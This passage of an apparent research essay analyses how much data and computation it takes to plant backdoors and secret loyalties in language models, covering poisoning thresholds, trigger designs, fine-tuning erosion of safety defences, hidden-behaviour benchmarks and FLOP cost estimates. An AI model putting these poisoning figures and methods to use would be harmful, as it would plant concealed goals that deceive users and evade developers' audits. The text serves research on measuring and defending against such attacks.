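For the backdoor they published the curve, which rises sharply between 640 and 832 training samples. For the loyalty they published only the end point. They write that the loyalty requires all of the roughly 60,000 samples, but a single end point can't establish this. The loyalty might have climbed steadily and been about to go higher. It might equally have reached 65% after 5,000 conversations and hardly moved afterwards. All that follows from the published figure is an upper limit:

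C(70%) ≤ 60,237 conversations

Lamerton and Roger trained each of the three diluted models on loyalty examples about 48,000 times and varied the amount of ordinary conversation mixed in, so those runs show the effect of dilution but not of having fewer examples.

The rate may have plateaued before training stopped. All three models ended within half a percentage point of each other, even though the largest has about twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. If the rate had still been climbing, some sizes might have got further than others. A ceiling set by the training data or the test would produce the same rate at every size. This is a guess, but a few measurements during training would settle it.

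The backdoor's curve counts samples as the model sees them, while 60,237 is the number of conversations in the file. Training went through the file about 1.35 times, so the model saw around 81,000 conversations. Using that count raises the upper limit on the ratio from 67 to about 90. The true ratio could be far smaller than either limit. With a threshold of 90% on the Grok-4 test, the ratio is undefined because the loyalty never reached that level.

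#### Payload complexity

Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload, the behaviour that a trigger releases, and not to any weakness of LoRA training. There is good evidence that LoRA training is not the cause, since the backdoor shows that the adapter can learn a new conditional behaviour quickly.

The first half is harder to establish because the two behaviours differ in more than their payloads. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, separate two properties of such behaviours. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger chosen in advance to the model's continuous assessment of its situation. Action-space breadth ranges from one fixed action to actions the model chooses using its own judgement. The loyalty is broader than the backdoor in both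 respects, so the model could have used the extra data to learn either kind of breadth.

The model's earlier training probably also made the loyalty harder to instill than the backdoor. A chat model has learned to refuse requests for help with political violence, and the loyalty has to override that refusal for one politician while leaving it intact for all the others. The backdoor only had to produce a harmless sentence of affection for the politician, which safety training does not discourage. The backdoor's test was also easier, since its trigger was the same phrase every time, while the loyalty had to appear in conversations from an unfamiliar writer.

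Two more training runs would largely separate these explanations. One would pair the fixed phrase with the varied encouragement, and the other would pair the judgement about the user's views with the fixed sentence. If the first run were slow and the second fast, the payload would be the part that needed more training. Until someone does this, the result supports only the claim that a behaviour that is broader in several respects at once took more data to train and still fell short.

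### Why publish the whole curve?

*A Few Steps Further* shows what readers gain from a full curve, although it is about removing refusals rather than instilling a goal. Developers of tampering defences usually test them against an attack of fixed length, but an attacker chooses the length after the model's release and can train for longer.

The team built six defences into each of four open-weight models and attacked every combination at three learning rates, giving 72 defended runs. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely early in training, and measured harmfulness and general ability at each one. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The mean increase was 0.372 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs the rise came during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in an undefended model.

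After three passes through the data on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528. An evaluation that stopped early enough could have shown a difference between these defences.

The curves also show changes that a final score would miss. When the team attacked a Qwen3 model protected by the VAA defence, again at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. With a threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded but its effect did not last. C(S) records the first crossing, so a careful study would also report whether the behaviour stayed above the threshold. General ability in the same run fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing on a four-choice test, which suggests that further training was badly damaging the model.

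VAA was the only clear exception to the erosion, keeping the Zephyr model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. But the protected model began with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, so some of that safety came with a loss of ability before any attack. By contrast, the Llama 2 model defended with Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness while its ability score rose.

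*A Few Steps Further* takes its recommendation to check attacks at increasing budgets from Carlini and colleagues. In 2019, they advised researchers to plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and make sure that doubling the number doesn't help. They could think of few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

A curve from one long run differs slightly from the one in the definition, because its early part overstates the effort an attacker needs. In these experiments the learning rate rose from zero for 337 steps, then declined slowly over the remaining 3,000 or so. The model at step 225 had therefore received only small updates. An attacker who planned to stop there would have used a faster schedule and probably got further. The team says that the early part of each curve doesn't show the minimum effort. Finding that minimum would take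 a separate, well-tuned run for each budget.

Training had used all 9,000 examples by step 1,125 and then repeated them. The curves therefore show the effect of more training on the same data, not how many different examples an attacker must collect. Each run used a single random seed.

Researchers who instill goals could publish such curves, but this would require more testing. Lamerton and Roger used 500 test conversations for each of seven models, or 3,500 in total. Repeating that test at 21 checkpoints would take 10,500 conversations for one model. Testing five or six checkpoints would be feasible, and would be enough to show whether the curve has leveled off or is still rising.

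### A goal or a learned pattern?

Even if a model passed every test with a high score, some researchers would hesitate to say that it has a goal. Both they and those who disagree can cite the secret loyalty to support their view.

A sceptic can point to the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without refusal examples. In 39% of conversations in which the user wanted to act against the politician it was supposed to serve, it encouraged extreme acts, which an agent that wanted him to succeed would not do. Lamerton and Roger conclude that this model had learned something closer to "extreme content about this person" than "extreme content that helps this person". It also favoured other politicians who resembled him, and hardly ever those who didn't. On this view, the refusal examples in the main training set only narrowed the pattern until it matched the researchers' description on the cases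 they thought to test, without turning it into a goal, and the poor results with Petri show the limits of that narrowing. In their forum post, Lamerton and Roger say that in the two smaller models it is difficult to tell the loyalty from a general willingness to encourage extremism, though the 32-billion-parameter model was clearer.

The main models, however, do track who benefits. They distinguished the politician from eight others in conversations that another language model had written, and they distinguished helping him from merely supporting him. In a separate check on the 7-billion-parameter model, direct questions and similar techniques detected the loyalty in 18% of attempts when the questions named the right politician and in 4 to 8% when they named one of four others. It would be hard to find a short description that predicts the model's behaviour better than "it favours this man".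 If that description keeps predicting its behaviour in new situations, it is hard to say what more a goal would add. People, too, sometimes fail to act on their goals in situations that call for them.

The sceptic's case is stronger for these models because the one result that could distinguish a pattern from a goal is missing. Both would produce the same behaviour in conversations that resemble the training data, but different behaviour when the model can help the politician only in a way it was never shown. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That habit alone doesn't show whether the model had a goal either. It would look more like loyalty if the model also protected that person's interests in, say, a commercial question where his opinions were irrelevant.

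Attempts to measure goal-directedness have not settled the dispute. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a relative definition of agency, based on whether a system's behaviour fits the description of an agent better than that of a device. The answer then depends partly on which descriptions the observer compares, a worry reflected in the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

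*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more practical approach and measures how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a goal it has been given. This separates two reasons for failure, since a model may do badly at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully try. Researchers could adapt the idea to instilled goals. They would first instruct an ordinary copy of the model to favour a fictional politician in a range of harmless tasks and record how well it manages. They would then give the trained model the same tasks without the instruction:

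goal-directedness = (benefit to the politician without instruction) / (benefit with instruction)

with both benefits measured relative to an untrained model that has no instruction. A value near 1 would mean that training had instilled about as much favouritism as the model is capable of, and a value near 0 that it had taught only the cases in the training data.

The ratio can fail to detect a secret goal. A model that favoured the politician only when nobody was likely to notice would score low, just like a model with no real goal. A low score therefore couldn't refute a claim that training had instilled the goal, though a high score could support it.

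## What does the number of training examples show?

Once a study has set its success threshold, it still needs a way to measure effort. Most studies count training examples, which is easy to do and doesn't depend on hardware. But two teams that both report 1,000 examples may have done quite different amounts of training.

### Five ways to count the same data

If a model trains three times on a file of 1,000 different texts, it sees 1,000 unique examples but has 3,000 exposures to them. Repeating the same example can be less effective than training on varied ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model a new fact by training it repeatedly on one statement. Increasing the training from 24 steps to 192 did not improve the model's answers to questions that required it to apply the fact or combine it with others. Training for the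 same 192 steps on 24 different prompts about the fact shrank the accuracy gap to 5.4 percentage points.

Even a count of poisoned examples can include the same text more than once. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) plants backdoors in a model that classifies prompts as harmless or as attacks. When the experiment calls for more poisoned examples than there are source texts, the procedure can reuse a text.

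Counting tokens accounts for length, since one example may be a sentence and another several pages. Counting the training steps that contain a poisoned example accounts for how examples are grouped into batches. Ten poisoned examples contribute to one weight update if they are all in the same batch, but to ten updates if each is in a separate batch.

The poison fraction is the share of training examples, or of training tokens, that are poisoned. It depends on whether the poisoned examples replace clean ones or are added to them. If 500 poisoned examples replace half of a 1,000-example file, the fraction is 50%, but if they are added to the 1,000, it is 33%.

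The pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, who planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, can be converted into all five units. Their poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so for the model with 13 billion parameters:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

The number of steps depends on the batch size. The table assumes one pass through the data with batches of 2.1 million tokens, the size the same team used in a separate experiment.

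| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Unique poisoned documents | 250 | 250 |
| Exposures to them | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Steps containing poison | about 245 of 5,700 | about 250 of 124,000 |
| Poison fraction | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The fraction falls by a factor of about 22 from the smaller model to the larger, while the other measures of the poison hardly change.

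Token counts are also ambiguous. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. A document should therefore average roughly 800 tokens, not 1,680. The difference is probably because the random tokens came from the vocabulary of one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the models used another, which broke the gibberish into smaller pieces.

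### The 250-document result

Larger models normally train on more text, and a common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier poisoning studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that text, so attacking a larger model would take more documents. Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean data grew. They trained models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

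To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity per token of the two sets of continuations. They set the threshold at a rise of 50, judging that the text looks noticeably degraded at that point. The exact value doesn't matter, because every successful model finished far above it.

The final results only place the minimum somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. They would have looked the same if the smallest model had needed 110 and the largest 240. Measurements during training are more informative, and they show that models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages. At each stage, the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results across seeds overlapped between model sizes throughout training.

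A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German when the trigger appears. The team resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whatever the rate.

The model did need more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour when the poisoned batches were 25% or 50% poison than when they were 10%. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so denser batches use more examples to reach that number. When the batches were entirely poison, the attack succeeded after four of them, whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Four batches is very few steps, but at 1,024 examples per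 batch it is about 4,000 poisoned examples.

#### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. However, that number doesn't include the refusals of harmful requests in each dataset, one for every poisoned example.

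They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted the results with a formula:

success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for the β that gives a success rate s:

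β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ) / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on β. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β by about 17%, while the fraction required falls to roughly a hundredth of what it was. The published 0.9 is too heavily rounded to predict β, but it cancels out of this comparison. The phrase "near-constant" in the paper's title is therefore accurate, at least within the range the researchers tested. They warn that other formulas would fit the same data.

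The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A count of poisoned examples reported without the learning rate can therefore be off by a factor of four or five for someone using different settings.

The units in the corresponding formula for Pythia are confusing. The formula gives a success rate of 90% at β = 4, which matches the four fully poisoned batches, but Souly and colleagues define β as a number of examples. It would be very surprising if four examples were enough to reach that rate.

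#### How long the backdoor lasts

The number of training examples doesn't determine how long a behaviour will last. After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, and the German backdoor weakened slowly. The backdoors produced by three mixtures of poisoned and clean data all worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

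Training aimed at the behaviour removed it much faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo models poisoned with 90 or 180 examples, training on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, so undoing most of the backdoor took about as many examples as creating it.

The 250-document result is less alarming than it first sounds, because commercial models go through a lot of training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Their pretraining results also cover only backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

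More recent work has begun to test more complicated behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors in models of up to 4 billion parameters through three kinds of later training, and lists its runs by both document count and poisoning rate. A rate alone can be misleading. The largest model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents.

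### Do larger models need more examples?

An earlier study, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), concluded instead that larger models are harder to attack. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes to name the emotion in a message, and planted a backdoor meant to trigger the answer "joy". The backdoor was meant to work only when one trigger word appeared in the instruction and another in the message. They judged that the 7-billion-parameter model needed a poison fraction of 3%, the 13-billion model 5%, and the 30-billion model 10%.

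All three Llama models trained on the same 16,000 original examples, so 3%, 5% and 10% correspond to 480, 800 and 1,600 examples. The larger models therefore appear to need more examples whether the amount is expressed as a fraction or a count. The disagreement with Souly and colleagues does not seem to arise from one study reporting fractions and the other counts.

The full results are less clear than the conclusion. The table gives how often the backdoor worked at each level of poisoning.

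| Examples with both triggers | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (1%) | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 480 (3%) | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 800 (5%) | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 1,600 (10%) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 2,400 (15%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 80%, all three model sizes first succeed at 480 examples. With 160 examples, both larger models do better than the smallest. The claim that the largest model needs 1,600 examples depends on its drop to 50% at 800, after it had reached 97% with fewer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes overlearns when not to respond, but the drop could also be chance. They averaged three evaluations of each setting, apparently of the same trained model, so the average would not show how much results vary between training runs.

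Their explanation for the size effect is also doubtful. They say a larger model needs more data to adjust all its parameters, but they trained with a version of LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoning in models that reason step by step, found that attacks worked better on larger models.

The models in the two studies also had to learn different things. Huang and colleagues needed a backdoor that would not activate when only one of the two words appeared, or when both appeared in the wrong places, so they added five sets of counterexamples, each as large as the set of triggered examples. The "10%" setting therefore added 1,600 triggered examples and 8,000 counterexamples to the original 16,000 examples. Triggered examples made up about 6% of the final data, and triggered examples and counterexamples together made up 37.5%.

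Without any counterexamples, 160 triggered examples made the 7-billion-parameter model give the attacker's answer 99.9% of the time. But the model also gave that answer almost every time both words appeared together in the message, which was not supposed to trigger it. With the counterexamples, 160 triggered examples made the model give the attacker's answer only 28% of the time. Much of the data in this study therefore served to teach the model when not to give that answer, so it would be wrong to compare the study's 480 examples with the 250 documents as if both achieved the same thing.

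In all the studies, models needed a few hundred examples or fewer to learn a simple trigger response. The results conflict on whether that number grows with model size, but those from the 72 models, with three seeds each, are better evidence than those from one run per setting. Neither set of results shows what happens above 30 billion parameters or with more complex behaviour.

### When the fraction matters

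Other fine-tuning studies support the use of a count. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make a 4-billion-parameter model call software tools covertly, and varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately over 161 runs. With a success threshold of 90%, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction of the data. Near the boundary between failure and success, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

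*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The same number of examples produced different behaviour in different models. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer "Sure" and then stop, without producing any harmful content.

The threshold may be constant within one experiment but differ by a factor of 20 between experiments, so 250 documents is not a general estimate of how many are needed to change a model.

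*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is a clear exception to the constant count. One model wrote poisoned responses to prompts that began with the name Michael, and the original model wrote clean responses to other prompts. Training Qwen3-8B on both was meant to make it answer in German only for users named Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German, and 100,000 produced at most 4%. Adding clean examples made the backdoor appear. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. In this case the clean examples help instill the behaviour, perhaps because the model learns from the contrast, so counting only the poisoned examples would be a poor way to measure the effort.

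The fraction of poisoned data also matters when clean data encourages the opposite behaviour. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tried to make models prefer one of two named entities, without a trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens raised the preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. At a given rate, the effect was about the same in base models of different sizes. Fine-tuning the models into assistants removed more of the effect in the larger ones. The smallest kept about 40% of the shift, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.

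The difference is plausibly due to competition from clean text. Clean text almost never contains a made-up trigger, so adding more of it should do little to change how the model responds to one. But clean text does mention real people and companies, and each mention can shift the model's preference back toward what it was before.

General damage to a model follows the fraction too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text, compared with a matching model trained without poison. If ε is the poison fraction, the relative increase Δ roughly follows a power law:

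Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The fraction enters naturally because training minimises a weighted average of the errors on the two kinds of data:

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison

If these errors varied smoothly around a well-defined best solution, the exponent a would generally be 2, so ten times the poison would do a hundred times the damage. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the useful information. They measured average quality and used larger poison fractions than the backdoor studies, so their results don't contradict the constant counts.

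A goal is probably more like a preference between two entities than like gibberish after a nonsense word. A model secretly loyal to a politician has to respond to ordinary political conversation, where clean data also shapes its behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models showed somewhat lower rates of loyalty, which is consistent with this. The number of examples needed to instill a goal may therefore not stay constant as the amount of clean data grows.

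### Conversations, documents and minimums

The number of examples needed also depends on what they contain. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poisoned training examples designed to make a model insert particular names, places or years into its answers. Across 12 models, poisoned examples that mentioned the target five times succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 26.0% for examples that mentioned it once. After training on ten poisoned examples containing seven different years, models produced 39 different years on average. Models generalised much less from ten examples with people's names, presumably because names are a much larger and less regular category.

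The best example for behaviours closer to goals is *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri and colleagues instilled 14 behaviours, ranging from flattering every user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents. They trained on the data once with a batch size of 8, which took 750 steps for the conversations and 5,000 for the documents.

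The 3,000 demonstrations among the conversations came from scenarios that included borderline cases in which the behaviour was not supposed to appear, so probably fewer than 3,000 conversations showed it. Training computed the error only on the assistant's messages, so the users' messages served as context but the model did not learn to write them.

The synthetic documents described the behaviours without demonstrating them. For each behaviour, one language model invented a story about researchers discovering it in a fictional model called PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts, and another model turned these into 40,000 texts. The trained model had to learn from the texts how PRISM-4 behaves, then behave that way when told that it was PRISM-4. This extra step could plausibly increase the number of examples needed.

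The dataset sizes don't show how much data each behaviour requires. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted models that reliably showed each behaviour so that they could test auditing methods, and they didn't need to find the smallest dataset that would work. We know only that 40,000 documents were sufficient. The researchers also used the same two dataset sizes for all 14 behaviours, so we can't tell from the sizes whether a secret loyalty takes more data than flattery.

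As with the secret loyalty, a single success gives only an upper limit on the cost C. A failure with less effort adds a lower limit:

- gibberish after a trigger: 100 < C ≤ 250 documents
- a behaviour in *AuditBench*, by conversations: C ≤ 6,000
- the same behaviour, by documents: C ≤ 40,000

The two upper limits for *AuditBench* are compatible with documents needing more examples than conversations, the same number, or fewer.

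Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of these behaviours after a further round of training that taught the models not to admit to them. That round included 1,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, so that the models would not lose it. Even the models trained on documents had therefore seen demonstrations by the time of the test, so the strength scores don't isolate the effect of the documents. The team separately reports that the documents were enough by themselves to instill the behaviour.

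Even a minimum found by careful search applies only to one kind of example, one model and one set of training settings. Better examples could lower it. Near the minimum, chance decides whether a run succeeds, as in *SilentCall*, so a study should define the minimum as the number of examples at which a stated share of runs succeeds, such as four out of five.

### Which count should a study report?

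The most useful single figure is the number of unique examples that show the behaviour. It measures how much material someone has to write or generate, and for trigger responses it usually predicts success better than the fraction does. A study should report it with the number of passes through the data, the average length in tokens, the batch size, and the learning rate. It should also list counterexamples and ordinary examples separately, because they may account for most of the effort, as in the two-word backdoor, or determine whether the behaviour appears at all, as in *Homeopathic Learning*. Readers can use these figures to calculate exposures, tokens, steps and the fraction.

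The fraction instead measures how contaminated the data is, which matters to a developer who wants to find poison by checking documents at random. Suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens and the developer reads 10,000 of them. Although the attacker has done the same amount of work in both cases, the developer's chance of coming across at least one of the 250 poisoned documents is about 19% in the data for the 600-million-parameter model but only 1% in the data for the 13-billion-parameter model.

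A percentage doesn't show how much data was used unless the dataset's size is also known. In the emotion dataset, 1% was 160 examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining data, 1% would be 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,000 times as much text as the backdoor required.

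## How much computation does it take?

Counting tokens is less confusing than counting examples, but it ignores the size of the model. Training on a million tokens takes far more computation for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 600 million. Measuring computation accounts for both the data and the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a reader can estimate the number of FLOPs from the model's size and the number of training tokens, which many studies publish.

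### From tokens to FLOP

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so reading or writing one token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of weights. Training also has to work backwards from the model's error. For each layer, the training program calculates how the error depends on the layer's input, so that it can pass the correction back to earlier layers. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them. Each of these calculations is about as large as the forward pass. For D tokens:

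2ND (forward) + 2ND (passing the error back) + 2ND (adjusting the weights) = 6ND

With a LoRA adapter the original weights stay fixed, so the program skips the last term and needs about 4ND. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) gives the adapter's own computation as 6r(d_in + d_out) FLOP per token for one layer, where r is the adapter's rank (its width) and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a rank-64 adapter adds about 2% to the 4ND. Training the adapter therefore takes about two thirds of the computation needed to train all the original weights, although it has only 1.6% as many weights as the layer.

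Published formulas differ. *DATE-LM* (2025) gives 4ND for LoRA. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) counts the backward pass only for the adapter, which gives about 2ND. That is too low, because the error must still be propagated back through the fixed weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers, as *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) explains. The true figure can also exceed 4ND, because checkpointing, a common way to save memory, discards intermediate results and repeats the forward pass when they are needed. This brings LoRA training back up to about 6ND. Reported figures for the same run could therefore differ by a factor of three. Some teams also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total, as *Budgeted LoRA* (2026) notes.

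The formulas omit the per-token computation that grows with the length of the text, which is minor for documents of a few hundred tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the weights, so N should count only those.

### From FLOP to hours and money

Two more steps lead to a price:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

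A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second that its manufacturer claims. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves, and it is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

A realistic value for utilisation is about 32%, based on the pretraining runs of Tice and colleagues. Each run trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which required 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and took about 20,000 H100-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, compared with Nvidia's peak figure for the H100 of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ in the 16-bit format usual for training.

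Figures in GPU-hours and dollars go out of date because everything they depend on changes, except the FLOP count. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak speed of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the same job takes about three times as many hours on it at the same utilisation. Rental prices depend on the year, the supplier and the length of the contract. Using fewer FLOP may not save time either. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) derives the same one-third reduction per layer, but its title suggests that training may not speed up by as much. A study that reports hours or dollars should name the chip, the price and the date, and give the token count so that readers can work out the FLOP.

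### A poisoned pretraining run

Assuming 6ND and a single pass through the data, pretraining one of the largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned took

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

The share of the 420,000 poisoned tokens was

6 × 13 billion × 420,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

At the speed Tice and colleagues achieved, the whole run would take about 18,000 H100-hours and cost $45,000, at an assumed price of $2.50 per hour. The poisoned tokens would take less than two minutes on one GPU and cost about seven cents.

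The developer, not the attacker, pays both amounts. Seven cents alone would not buy this backdoor, because the poisoned documents produce it only as part of a training run that teaches the model everything else. The attacker needs almost no computation, because a short program can assemble documents of random gibberish without a language model.

The researchers trained 72 models to establish that an attacker needs only 250 documents. Adding up 6ND over all of them gives about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or twelve times the largest single run. At the same speed and price, that is roughly 220,000 GPU-hours and $550,000.

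### A model trained on synthetic documents

The models of Sheshadri and colleagues are closer to having a goal, and whoever trains one has to pay for the computation. Their paper gives the number of synthetic documents, 40,000 per behaviour, but Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, reused four of the sets and counted the tokens. The sets contain between 13.2 and 14.4 million tokens each. The one describing a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, and withholds information from users who might harm animals, has 13.63 million. For a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.3 70B:

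4 × 70 billion × 13.63 million ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Meta says that it pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta also reports using 7.0 million H100-hours for this model. With the pretraining estimate, that would mean a utilisation of about 25%, which is plausible, so the estimate is at least roughly the right size.

The estimate for the adapter depends on several assumptions:

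- The training program did not repeat the forward pass to save memory. If it did, the figure rises to 5.7 × 10¹⁸.
- Only the documents' own tokens count. The documents averaged 341 tokens and the maximum length was 2,048. In the settings that Nutter and colleagues list, each document was processed separately, so the program may have filled the unused space with blank tokens. Filling every document to the maximum would multiply the computation by six. Filling each only to the length of the longest document in its batch, a common practice, would add much less.
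- The token count is right for Llama. Nutter and colleagues trained both Llama and Qwen models but give one count per set, and the two families split text slightly differently.

At 32% utilisation, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP takes a little over three H100-hours and costs about $8 at $2.50 an hour. Utilisation may be lower, because fine-tuning often runs less efficiently than pretraining and a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format doesn't fit in one H100's memory. At 10% utilisation, the same job takes about eleven H100-hours and costs about $27.

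The demonstration method probably takes even less computation. Nutter and colleagues report 0.71 million tokens for 1,000 conversations that show the animal-welfare behaviour. If all 6,000 conversations in the original training set were about that long, they would contain 4.3 million tokens, and training on them would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The document method uses nearly seven times as many examples as the demonstration method, but only about three times as much computation.

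The same amount of computation can also produce different results, and a FLOP count doesn't capture these differences. Nutter and colleagues compared two methods using the same documents and the same number of FLOP. The usual method trains the adapter on the finished assistant, while the other, which they call grafting, trains it on the base model and then adds it to the assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, the average score for how strongly the behaviour appeared was 74.6 out of 100 with the usual method and 42.5 with grafting, compared with 27.2 for the untrained model, but grafting did less damage to the model's other beliefs and preferences.

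### Fraction of pretraining compute

Researchers sometimes express effort as a share of the computation that went into pretraining, as OpenAI did when it said that InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2%. If the model is the same in both stages, its size cancels:

fraction = (k · N · D_tuning) / (6 · N · D_pretraining) = (k / 6) · (D_tuning / D_pretraining)

Here k is 6 for full fine-tuning and 4 for LoRA. The fraction is therefore little more than a ratio of two token counts. Like the poison fraction, it can fall without any change in effort. Meta pretrained Llama 2 70B, an older model of the same size, on 2 trillion tokens. Training an adapter on the animal-welfare documents would take about the same number of FLOP on either model, but the fraction would be 7.5 times as large for Llama 2.

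The worked examples show how far the measures can disagree:

| | 600-million-parameter model, gibberish | 13-billion-parameter model, gibberish | Llama 3.3 70B, animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that instill the behaviour | 420,000 | 420,000 | 13.6 million |
| FLOP spent on them | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| FLOP for pretraining | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10²² | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Fraction of pretraining | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | 0.00006% |
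| FLOP paid for by whoever instills it | almost none | almost none | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The animal-welfare behaviour took the least effort of the three as measured by the fraction, but the most as measured by FLOP. It took more than 100 times as many FLOP as the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. FLOP can also be misleading, because training on the same 250 documents took 22 times as many FLOP in the larger poisoned model as in the smaller one.

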